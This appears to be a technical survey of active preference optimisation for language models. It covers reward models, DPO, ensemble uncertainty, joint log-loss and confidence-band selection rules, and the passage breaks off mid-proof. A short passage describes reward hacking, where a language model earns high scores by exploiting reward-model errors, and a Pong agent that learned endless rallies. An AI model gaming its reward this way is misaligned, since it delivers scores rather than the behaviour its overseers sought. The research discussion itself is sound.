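# Active preference optimisation for language models: choosing comparisons by confidence bands, Thompson sampling and ensemble uncertainty

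## The labelling loop and what can be chosen in it

Active preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models on human judgements while using as few of those judgements as possible. After pre-training, a language model can continue text, but its answers vary widely in quality. To improve them, developers show a labeller two answers to the same prompt and record which one the labeller prefers. Each prompt and pair of answers sent to a labeller is a comparison (many papers say "query"). Training on comparisons is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

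Preference training can require many labelled comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) gives the example of zephyr-7b-beta, an open model whose preference training used a set of about 62,000. In a field such as medicine, each label may also take an expert's time, which is part of the motivation for *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026). A trainer learns more from some comparisons than from others, so active methods use the model's uncertainty to choose which comparison to label next.

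### From comparisons to a trained model

Most of this work rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how preferences arise. Every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and the chance that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

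Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot be used to measure how good the answers are in absolute terms.

Nobody observes r, so developers fit a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a small layer on top that outputs a single number. Given n labelled comparisons, with y⁺ the answer that won and y⁻ the answer that lost, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

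$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

The loss on a comparison is 0.11 if the model gave the winner a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the reward gap is one minus the probability the model gave the winner, so a label that confirms a confident prediction barely changes the model. A pair on which labellers split evenly is less informative than it seems, because if the model also predicts 0.5, each label produces a gradient of size 0.5 but the opposing labels cancel out.

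The next step varies. In classical RLHF, a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model to maximise the reward its answers earn, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the original model. A constant β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on.

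Best-of-N sampling does not change the language model's weights. The model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses it with N = 100 as a stand-in for reinforcement learning, partly because it takes less compute and needs less tuning. Increasing N makes the output follow the reward model more closely but moves it further from the original model.

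Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: the language model π that maximises reward minus the drift penalty has a closed form,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the reference copy and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it vanishes from the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

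$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward-model loss with the reward replaced by β times the log-ratio. An answer counts as highly rewarded when the trained model gives it a higher probability than the reference copy does.

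### One round of active selection

As Rafailov and colleagues note, preference training normally uses a fixed batch of comparisons that someone collected beforehand. Active selection turns collection into a loop, which Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, break into five steps:

1. Generate several candidate answers to each prompt in a batch. Their pipeline takes one answer from each of 30 open-weight language models.
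2. Estimate a reward for every candidate, along with a lower and an upper bound on it.
3. Select two of the candidates.
4. Obtain a label that says which of the two is better.
5. Refit the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, then take the next batch.

A selection rule, often called an acquisition function, performs the third step. It has to beat the baseline of random selection, which picks prompts and answers without using what the model has learned.

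Dwaracherla and colleagues ran the same kind of loop with 32 prompts per round. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidates for each prompt, which gave 4,950 possible pairs, and the labeller saw one of them. Each round produced 32 one-bit labels, and the reward model then trained on a store of at most the latest 3,200 comparisons.

Neither experiment used human labellers. Melikidze and colleagues used a large language model as judge. Dwaracherla and colleagues simulated the labels with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro, drawing each label from the Bradley–Terry formula. Software is the practical choice because an active rule picks pairs that nobody has labelled in advance, so the experimenter needs a labeller available in every round, and software is cheaper than people. As a result, a measured saving in labels often depends on a labeller that behaves just as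 the reward model assumes.

### What is open to choice

In each round, a method can choose the prompt, the first answer, the second answer, and whether to ask for a label, though few methods choose all four.

Dwaracherla and colleagues draw prompts at random and use the rule to pick both answers. This is a natural choice because prompts come from users and candidate answers are easy to generate, though theorists have constructed problems on which choosing prompts at random provably fails. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) instead use a rule that selects from a fixed pool of items, each a prompt with two answers. The rule therefore chooses the prompt and the pair together but cannot obtain new answers. The fixed pool lets them use datasets that people have already labelled, hiding each label until the rule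 picks the item.

The two answers can be chosen in different ways. The theoretical algorithm of Ji and colleagues draws one answer uniformly at random as a baseline, then picks the answer with the highest optimistic estimate of its advantage over that baseline. If the uncertainty about the gap between the two is already below a set threshold, the algorithm does not request a label. The practical version, built on DPO, trains the language model on its own predicted labels for the skipped pairs. This saves labels when the model's confident predictions are right, but reinforces its errors when they are wrong.

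Deciding whether to ask for a label makes most sense when items arrive one at a time. Truong's lecture slides, in *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, call this stream-based selection, where an item the rule passes over cannot be selected later. Pool-based selection can return to it. Language models complicate this distinction because the candidates come from a model that may be in training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that an RLHF learner influences both which data exist and which get labelled.

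### Two kinds of uncertainty

Any rule for choosing uncertain comparisons has to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more labels would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from labellers' real disagreement or inconsistency, which remains however many labels are collected.

Suppose a reward model consists of four networks fitted to the same comparisons from different starting points (a deep ensemble), and each network gives its own probability that the first answer wins.

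| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pair two | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A rule that uses only the average prediction cannot distinguish these pairs. Suppose the four members are equally plausible accounts of what labellers want, and the labeller picks the first answer. On pair two, members 2 and 4 gave that result nine times the probability that members 1 and 3 did. The combined weight on members 2 and 4 therefore rises from 50% to 90%, and the averaged prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.82. On pair one, all four members gave the result the same probability, so the label changes neither the weights nor the prediction of 0.5.

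The variance of the label splits in the same way. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, gives the standard decomposition, in which total variance is the variance of the members' predictions (epistemic) plus the average of p(1 − p) over the members (aleatoric). Both pairs have a total variance of 0.25. For pair one, all of it is aleatoric, while for pair two, 0.16 is epistemic and 0.09 is aleatoric.

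The example makes ensembles look slightly more reliable than they are. Four members that all predict 0.5 may have learned from many similar near-ties, or they may all have learned too little about such comparisons, and their predictions would be the same in both cases. How well disagreement between members measures this lack of knowledge depends on how the ensemble is built.

Aleatoric uncertainty is large in practice. Melo and colleagues put agreement between labellers at 60% to 75% in typical preference datasets. In the simulator of Dwaracherla and colleagues, asking the same question twice produces the same label only 62% of the time on average, about the rate expected for a pair where three in four labellers favour the same answer. The Bradley–Terry model attributes all of this randomness to the label and none to the reward. Under that assumption, as *RewardUQ* explains, any uncertainty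 about the reward is epistemic, so it makes sense to choose comparisons that reduce it. Some researchers allow the rewards to be noisy too, in which case a wide spread of plausible rewards is no longer a sure sign that a label would help.

Ensemble disagreement was used to choose comparisons before it was applied to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They generally fitted three reward predictors, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they meant to show, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and found that on some tasks it led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. In a separate test, they collected all the labels at the start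 instead of throughout training, and results were poor. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. These early results gave strong support for collecting labels during training, but only mixed support for choosing pairs by disagreement.

### The dueling bandit, and three different goals

Most of the theory is set in the contextual dueling bandit. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks from a set of actions and sees a result only for what it picked. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, study the version in which each round presents a context, the learner picks two actions, and the only feedback is which one won. They had web search in mind, where the context is the user's query and the actions are rival rankings of documents. For a language model, the context is the prompt and the actions are answers.

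There may be no best answer overall, even when each user's preferences are consistent. Suppose there are three equal groups of users, one ranking the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and the last C, A, B. Two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so every answer loses to another. Dudík and colleagues therefore look for a randomised choice that wins at least half the time against any rival, which always exists. The Bradley–Terry model rules out such cycles by assumption, since it gives each answer a numerical reward and the answer with the highest reward is best. No set of rewards reproduces the three groups' preferences, and a model fitted to them would give each answer in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred.

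How to count the learner's mistakes is also a choice. One option is to let it explore freely for a fixed number of rounds and judge only its final choice. The other is to count every poor action along the way, in a running total called regret. Judging only the final choice suits a labelling project, because reading bad answers does little harm to paid labellers. Regret fits better when the labellers are also the customers.

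The methods have three different goals, and a rule for choosing comparisons that works well for one can work badly for another. Dwaracherla and colleagues want the best answer to each prompt, and measure how often their simulator prefers the reward model's top candidate to an ordinary answer from Gemini Nano. Melo and colleagues want to predict every preference correctly with the fewest labels, and score the probabilities their model assigns to labellers' choices. Melikidze and colleagues want a dataset that produces a good model, so they train models on the data each rule collected and compare benchmark results.

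Suppose a prompt has ten candidate answers, two clearly good and eight clearly bad, and the reward model's ranking within each group is uncertain. Only the comparison between the two good answers helps to find the best one. Predicting every preference also requires the order of the eight bad answers, which form 28 pairs. A training dataset may gain most from comparing a good answer with a bad one, even though the reward model could have predicted that label.

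## How a reward model is made to express uncertainty

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, which doesn't show whether it is based on thousands of similar comparisons or none. Most active methods therefore fit several reward functions to the same labels and use the spread of their scores to estimate epistemic uncertainty. This takes little enough compute to be common practice, but the evidence that the spread tracks epistemic uncertainty is mixed.

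### Several heads on a frozen backbone

Training ten complete language models as reward models would be expensive. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained ten small networks on top of a single language model instead. To score a new answer, this kind of ensemble goes through the following steps:

1. The language model, called the backbone, reads the prompt and answer once and produces an embedding, which is the vector of numbers at its last layer.
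2. Each small network, or head, turns the embedding into a reward. Their heads had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each started from its own random weights.
3. The average of the K rewards is the estimate.
4. The standard deviation of the K rewards is the uncertainty.

$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y), \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

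Training updates only the heads, while the backbone stays frozen. The heads are all trained on the same labels, so their scores agree more closely on answers similar to those in the training data. On unfamiliar answers, the labels constrain the scores less, and they still differ because the heads started from different weights. Melikidze and colleagues use the same design and get their lower and upper bounds by subtracting and adding a fixed multiple of u.

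Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so the spread in each answer's reward can overstate uncertainty about which answer is preferred. Suppose three heads score answer A at 1, 3 and 5, and answer B at 0, 2 and 4. The gap is 1 for every head, which gives A a 73% chance of winning. But each answer's reward has a standard deviation of 2, so bounds of one standard deviation run from 1 to 5 for A and from 0 to 4 for B. The usual way to bound the preference probability is to take the smallest and largest gaps that these ranges allow, which gives a range of 5% to 99%. This range is wide only because the heads' rewards differ by a constant that comparison labels cannot determine.

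*RewardUQ* deals with this by penalising the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which keeps every head's scores centred near zero. In the example, perfect centring would give 0.5 and −0.5 in all three heads, removing the false uncertainty. A rule can also avoid the problem by computing each head's preference probability and measuring the spread across heads.

### The epistemic index and the loss

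*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) describes a wider class of models that includes ensembles. An epistemic neural network, or ENN, takes the usual input x and an epistemic index z, drawn at random from a fixed reference distribution. Holding z fixed gives one ordinary function of x. Variation in the output as z changes represents uncertainty that future data might resolve. An ensemble of ten heads is an ENN in which z selects the head and is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10.

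The index z can also be a continuous vector, so that one network yields any number of reward functions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) tests one such design, the epinet, a small network that takes z and features from a larger base network and adds a correction to the base network's output. Part of the epinet is a set of random functions that stay fixed during training and provide the initial variation. On synthetic problems, the epinet matched large ensembles with orders of magnitude less computation. The data for those problems came from networks with two layers and 50 hidden units, which are tiny compared with language models. Dwaracherla and colleagues chose the plain ensemble, though they say other ENN designs offer a better trade-off between computation and quality.

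They train the ENN by minimising

$$L_{\text{ENN}}(\theta) = \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\tilde\theta\rVert_2 \;+\; \int p_Z(dz)\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)} -\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+\mid z)-r_\theta(x,y^-\mid z)\big)$$

For ten heads, the integral is the average of ten ordinary cross-entropy losses. The penalty pulls each head towards its own weights at the start of training, θ̃, whereas standard regularisation pulls all weights towards zero.

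A toy case shows why this matters. Give each head a single weight w, and fit it by squared error to n noisy observations of that weight, with a penalty λ(w − w₀)² for moving away from its starting value w₀. The best fit is

$$w = \frac{\sum y_i + \lambda w_0}{n+\lambda}$$

Two heads are fitted to the same observations, so the sum cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the gap between them is λ/(n + λ) times the initial gap. With λ = 10, the disagreement halves after 10 observations and falls to a tenth after 90. Where there are no observations, it stays at its full size, as epistemic uncertainty should. If the penalty pulls towards zero instead, w₀ drops out of the formula and the heads agree exactly, even with no data. Real heads are nonlinear and may still disagree, but the amount of disagreement then depends on chance details of training.

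The spread before any labels arrive is therefore also a design choice. The initial heads act as samples from a prior over reward functions, and the data don't determine how varied that prior should be. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried three scales for the heads' outputs and values of λ spanning a factor of 10,000, then chose the settings that worked best. They also kept the penalty fixed while the sum of losses grew, so the penalty's influence faded as labels came in.

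This penalty's pull may matter less when there are plenty of labels. When *RewardUQ* tuned its settings on about 62,000 comparisons, the best weight on the penalty was zero for two of its ten backbones. Active selection usually starts with far fewer labels, when differences between the initial heads matter most.

### Adapters, dropout and a single linear head

Reward heads that share a frozen backbone can differ only in how they use the information in its embedding. If the backbone maps a correct proof and a subtly wrong one to almost the same vector, each head will give the two proofs almost the same reward, and the ensemble will show little uncertainty about the difference between them. Other designs let the ensemble members process the text differently.

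Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each large weight matrix and adds a trainable correction, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, against 16.8 million in the full matrix. An ensemble can therefore share one language model and store only a small adapter for each member. Running the ensemble still takes a lot of computation, because the members' calculations diverge from the early layers on, so eight adapters need eight passes through the model for every answer. With 100 candidates per prompt, that makes 800 passes, compared with 100 for an ensemble of heads.

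Monte Carlo dropout trains only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. The Monte Carlo version also does this during prediction, so each random selection (a mask) gives a slightly different reward. This takes little storage, but the masked networks share one set of trained weights. The spread of their rewards also depends partly on the dropout rate, which the designer sets, so the spread need not shrink as labels accumulate.

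A Bayesian linear head has no members at all. It computes the reward as a weighted sum of the entries in the embedding and works out the uncertainty about the weights from a formula. The uncertainty is large for an answer whose embedding points in a direction that past comparisons have barely covered. The same geometry gives the confidence ellipsoid on which the theory of confidence-band rules rests. *RewardUQ* compares all four designs:

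| Design | Members | What differs between members | Work to score one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on a frozen backbone | 20 | Weights of the small heads | One backbone pass, 20 small networks |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 | Adapters throughout the model, plus a linear head | Eight passes |
| Dropout in a DPO-trained model | 20 masks | Units switched off before the output layer | One pass, 20 output layers, plus the reference model |
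| Bayesian linear head | None | Nothing; a formula gives the spread | One backbone pass, one matrix calculation |

Direct comparisons favour ensembles over dropout. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) tested both methods with five members and found that dropout barely improved on a single model, while the ensemble of LoRA adapters clearly did. The adapters differed because they started from different random weights and saw the training data in different orders. Adding more members brought diminishing gains. The paper measured the quality of predictions but did not use them to choose what to label.

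In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) used ensembles and dropout to choose comparisons in simulated control tasks, such as steering a ball through a maze. On the five tasks they picked as real tests of a learned reward, choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement beat random selection four times, while choosing by disagreement between dropout masks did worse than random selection four times. In the larger of two mazes, the ensemble scored 86, random selection 72 and dropout 53, where 100 is the score from training on the true reward. These scores are averages over only three runs, so some gaps may be noise. Still, a poor uncertainty estimate can evidently be worse than none, because it leads to labelling the wrong pairs.

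### Marginal and joint log-loss

A reward model can predict preferences well and still have useless uncertainty estimates. The standard measure of its predictions is the marginal log-loss, which is the cross-entropy loss from training, computed on new comparisons one at a time. To test the uncertainty, one can ask for the probability of several labels together. An ENN computes this joint prediction by multiplying the probabilities for each value of z and then averaging over z:

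$$P(c_1,\dots,c_\tau) = \int p_Z(dz)\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} P(c_t \mid z)$$

where c₁ to c_τ are the labels. A model with only one set of rewards can do no better than multiply its marginal probabilities.

Take a united ensemble with every member at 0.5, as on pair one of the earlier example, and a split one with members at 0.1 and 0.9, as on pair two. Any single label costs either of them a loss of 0.69. Now ask for two labels on the same pair:

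| | Both for A | One for each | Both for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Members split between 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

If labellers choose A nine times in ten, the expected joint log-loss is 1.39 for the united ensemble and 1.16 for the split one. If they are evenly divided, the united ensemble's loss is still 1.39 but the split one's rises to 1.65. Disagreement therefore lowers the joint loss only where the model has something to learn. The marginal loss is 0.69 in all four cases.

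The joint prediction also shows how a label would change the model's predictions. Dividing 0.41 by 0.5 gives 0.82, the split ensemble's updated prediction from the earlier example. A selection rule needs this information to find labels worth paying for.

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* describes a decision problem in which the same point matters. All actions but one give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The remaining action is equally likely to be one that always gives 1 or one that always gives 0. Trying it once would reveal which, but its marginal prediction is 0.5, like all the others. A learner with only marginal predictions can find this action only by luck, and its expected losses grow with the number of actions. A learner with joint predictions over two rewards can identify the action because its two rewards always match. In the same paper's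 synthetic tests, most methods did about as well as a single network on marginal loss but differed widely on joint loss, and those with better joint predictions tended to make better decisions.

Joint loss is hard to measure on random batches of language data. Labels for unrelated prompts are nearly independent, so a batch would have to be very large to show any dependence, and the computation grows exponentially with batch size. Dwaracherla and colleagues instead use dyadic sampling. They draw two comparisons and fill the batch by repeatedly picking one of the two, which makes the dependence between labels visible in a smaller batch. They then average the joint loss over many such batches.

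The researchers trained a single-score model and their ten-head ensemble on 40,000 comparisons each. The two had similar marginal loss, but the ensemble had a much lower dyadic joint loss. The researchers call this a sanity check, which seems about right, because a single-score model cannot represent dependence between labels and is therefore the weakest possible baseline. The labels also came from a simulator that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the researchers had used the same dyadic loss to choose the learning rates. The result shows that heads on one frozen backbone carry some information about what the model has yet to learn, but not how they compare with adapters or dropout.

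### Gleave and Irving's negative result

An earlier attempt to choose language-model comparisons by ensemble disagreement had failed. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built each member of the ensemble from a copy of the same pretrained model with 417 million parameters. They replaced its final layer with a randomly initialised one and then trained the whole network, so the members could differ in every layer. To add variety, they flipped a coin for each member and comparison to decide whether to count the comparison twice or not at all.

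The data were human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts, with about 93,000 comparisons available for training. At each step the algorithm drew 16 of them at random, chose one and revealed its label, up to a total of 4,096. Gleave and Irving tried three selection rules:

- **Uncertainty sampling** took the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 0.5.
- **Variance** took the comparison on which the members' probabilities varied most.
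- **Thompson sampling** picked a member at random and took the item to which it gave the highest reward.

None did significantly better than random selection in five runs, whether they measured accuracy on Reddit summaries or on summaries of news articles.

Uncertainty sampling failed because it cannot distinguish a pair of nearly equal responses from a pair the model has not learned to judge. The variance rule was meant to fix this but did not. Gleave and Irving suggested three possible reasons: the uncertainty estimates could be poor, the rule could be using them badly, or the comparisons could all be about equally informative.

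To separate these, they trained one model on all the human labels and used it as an artificial labeller with known preference probabilities. They then trained ensembles on a subset of comparisons with labels drawn from it. This let them measure the ensemble's actual error on each comparison and check whether it was larger where the members disagreed more. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Yet the averaged probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that predictions of, say, 70% came true about 70% of the time. Good calibration of the average is therefore little evidence that the disagreement is informative.

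A correlation of 0.36 is weak, though even perfect uncertainty estimates would not reach 1, because they predict only the likely size of an error, and a very uncertain model can still happen to be right. If the model were equally uncertain about every pair, the correlation would be near zero however good the estimates were. It is therefore not fully clear from the correlation whether the estimates are bad or the comparisons in the dataset are all about equally useful, and Gleave and Irving accept that random selection may be a strong baseline for summaries. They also point out that choosing from existing pairs may understate the benefit of active learning, since newly generated pairs could be more informative.

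They suspected that the members were too similar because all of them came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the result stays close to the original model, and members that all stay close to the same model tend to make similar predictions. On this view, the more pretraining helps, the less an ensemble can show about how uncertain its predictions are. They suggested pretraining several separate models, even if each had to be smaller.

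*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) provides the closest direct evidence. It studies reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models. This fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion. But separate pretraining did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members still made similar errors on some kinds of answer, and an ensemble cannot flag an error that all its members share.

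The ten-head ensemble of Dwaracherla and colleagues makes the suspicion harder to accept as a full explanation. Its members share even more than Gleave and Irving's did, since they all use the same frozen embedding, yet it still improved the joint loss. Both findings can be true, because a weak uncertainty signal is enough to beat a model with none. The experiments also differ in their labels, in the penalty that keeps heads near their starting weights, and in whether the selection rule can choose from freshly generated answers, and no one has varied these one at a time.

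### What the RewardUQ comparison adds

Most papers on active selection use one way of estimating uncertainty and never test it against others. *RewardUQ* evaluates the four designs in the table in the same way. It builds them on Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on Skywork reward models, which are versions of Qwen 3 already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter and dropout designs are tested only up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require. The paper trains the models on three preference datasets in turn, with 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and tests them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench.

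The main measure combines accuracy with confidence. A prediction counts as confident when the reward intervals of the two answers do not overlap. The ranking score adds credit for predictions that are confident and right, and subtracts a penalty for those that are confident and wrong:

$$RS_\alpha = \frac{CT}{w+\alpha(1-w)} - \frac{CF}{(1-w)+\alpha w}$$

where w is the share of all predictions that are right, CT the share that are confident and right, CF the share that are confident and wrong, and α = 0.2. Take a model that gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 40 of them confidently, and is confidently wrong on 5. Its score is 0.48 − 0.14 = 0.34. If it were confidently wrong on 15, the score would fall to 0.06.

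The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-labelled comparisons. The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of design. On ordinary Qwen 3 models, the two designs with a frozen backbone did worse than adapters and dropout, which both train the language model itself. Starting from a Skywork reward model greatly improved the frozen designs. Earlier work mostly used general-purpose backbones, so its uncertainty estimates may have been worse than necessary. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their overconfidence.

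The designs were much closer on calibration. For the 0.6-billion and 4-billion Qwen models trained on UltraFeedback, predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the bounds had errors below 0.01. In the wider results, the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion Qwen model was a clear exception, with much less reliable bounds. The test of the bounds is lenient because it counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside them, so a model whose bounds were always 0 and 1 would have no error. The ranking score penalises such a model, because it would never be confident. But that score depends on the width of the intervals, and the researchers used two standard deviations for the ensemble of heads and for dropout but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head.

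*RewardUQ* does not settle whether Gleave and Irving were right about shared pretraining. Each of its ensembles starts from a single pretrained model, so it offers no comparison with separately pretrained members, and it did not use any of the uncertainty estimates to choose labels. Its indirect evidence is mixed. Adapters outperformed frozen heads on general-purpose backbones, as expected if a shared embedding keeps the heads too similar. Yet the frozen heads improved when they shared a backbone with far more preference training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sharing more always makes uncertainty worse. Part of that improvement is higher accuracy, which the ranking score also rewards. Isolating the effect of shared pretraining would take an experiment that varies only the number of pretrained models behind the ensemble and then uses the ensemble's disagreement to select comparisons.

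## Confidence-band rules and their guarantees

Given lower and upper bounds on the value of every answer, a selection rule can pick the prompt where those bounds leave the most room for a bad choice. Bounds that hold for all prompts and answers at once form a confidence band, which makes it possible to prove how fast the remaining mistakes shrink as labels arrive. Two rules that choose the prompt as well as the answers have such a proof. AE-Borda (AE stands for active exploration) picks the prompt whose best answer is most uncertain, and Active Preference Optimization (APO) picks the pair of answers whose reward difference is most uncertain.

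Both proofs concern the suboptimality gap. A policy π assigns one answer to each prompt, and its gap is the reward it gives up on its worst prompt:

$$\text{SubOpt}(\pi) = \max_x\Big(\max_y r(x,y) - r(x,\pi(x))\Big)$$

The gap depends only on the final policy. It is a strict measure because it equals the policy's loss on its worst prompt, even if the policy is perfect on every other prompt. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* criticises this focus on the worst case and points out that the guarantees proved for the gap so far do not improve when the problem is easy. The gap also ignores the order of the answers below the best one.

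### How AE-Borda chooses

Mehta, Neopane and colleagues (2023), in *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits*, first stated the rule and its bound. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, then adapted it to language models. It rests on the contextual Borda function, which gives each answer its chance of beating an answer drawn uniformly at random:

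$$g(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim \text{Uniform}}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose a prompt has three answers with rewards 0, 1 and 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, and counting a comparison of an answer with itself as a coin flip, their Borda scores are 0.26, 0.42 and 0.83. These scores rank the answers in the same order as the rewards, so the answer with the highest Borda score also has the highest reward.

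The Borda function turns a problem about pairs into one about single answers. If a labeller compares y with a random opponent, the chance that y wins is exactly g(x, y), so the label is a noisy measurement of y's score. The learner can then use ordinary regression. Mehta and colleagues use kernel ridge regression, which predicts the score of an answer from the labels of similar answers, with a function called a kernel measuring the similarity. The regression also gives a spread s(x, y) for every prediction. For an answer that labellers have already judged n times, with no similar answers in the data, the formula reduces to

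$$s^2 = \frac{\lambda}{n+\lambda}$$

if the initial spread is 1 and λ is the strength of the regularisation. With λ = 1, the spread falls from 1 to about 0.32 after nine labels. Labels on similar answers reduce it too, but by less.

As with ensembles, the upper bound U(x, y) and the lower bound L(x, y) are the prediction plus and minus a multiple m of the spread. In each round, AE-Borda then takes four steps:

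1. Select the prompt with the largest gap between its best upper bound and its best lower bound, $\max_y U(x,y) - \max_y L(x,y)$.
2. Select the answer to that prompt with the highest upper bound.
3. Draw the second answer uniformly at random.
4. Obtain the label and refit the regression.

The two maxima in step 1 can come from different answers. Take two prompts with two answers each:

| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
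|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, answer A | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Prompt 1, answer B | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Prompt 2, answer C | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Prompt 2, answer D | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The gap is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 for prompt 1 and 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35 for prompt 2, so the rule selects prompt 2 and answer D. Answer B has the widest band, but it cannot be the best answer to prompt 1 because its upper bound is below A's lower bound. AE-Borda therefore uses no labels to estimate how bad B is.

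When the labels run out, the final policy picks, for each prompt, the answer with the highest lower bound recorded in any round.

### The AE-Borda theorem

After T labels, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy satisfies

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi_T) \le O\!\left(\frac{L_1}{\sqrt T}\Big(B + \Gamma_T\sqrt{\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\Big)\right)$$

where O(·) hides a constant factor. Γ_T is the maximum information gain, the most that T noisy observations could reveal about the reward function, and it is larger for kernels that allow more complicated functions. B and L₁ come from the theorem's assumptions:

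- The chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, as in the Bradley–Terry model.
- The reward function and the Borda function are both smooth in the sense set by the kernel, with a norm of at most B. The learner knows B.
- A loss of reward always shows up as a loss of Borda score. If y falls short of the best answer by some amount of reward, it falls short in Borda score by at least 1/L₁ times that amount.

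Theorists usually assume smoothness only for the reward function. Mehta and colleagues cannot derive it for the Borda function, so they checked it numerically. They drew 1,000 random reward functions for each of six combinations of prompt and answer dimensions, and estimated the norms of each one and its Borda function. The Borda function had the smaller norm at least 89% of the time in five of the combinations, but only 16% of the time in the simplest, which had no prompt and a one-dimensional answer. The test functions were smooth random functions of a few numbers, so the check gives limited support for the assumption when the rewards are for text.

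The constant L₁ can also be large. The sigmoid's slope falls from 0.25 at a reward difference of zero to about 0.01 at a difference of 4.6. If most answers to a prompt are very poor, two good answers both beat nearly all of them and have almost the same Borda score, even if labellers clearly prefer one to the other. A finite L₁ exists if rewards are bounded, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the largest reward difference.

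The proof shows why the rule selects prompts as it does:

1. By the third assumption, the policy's loss of reward at any prompt is at most L₁ times its loss of Borda score.
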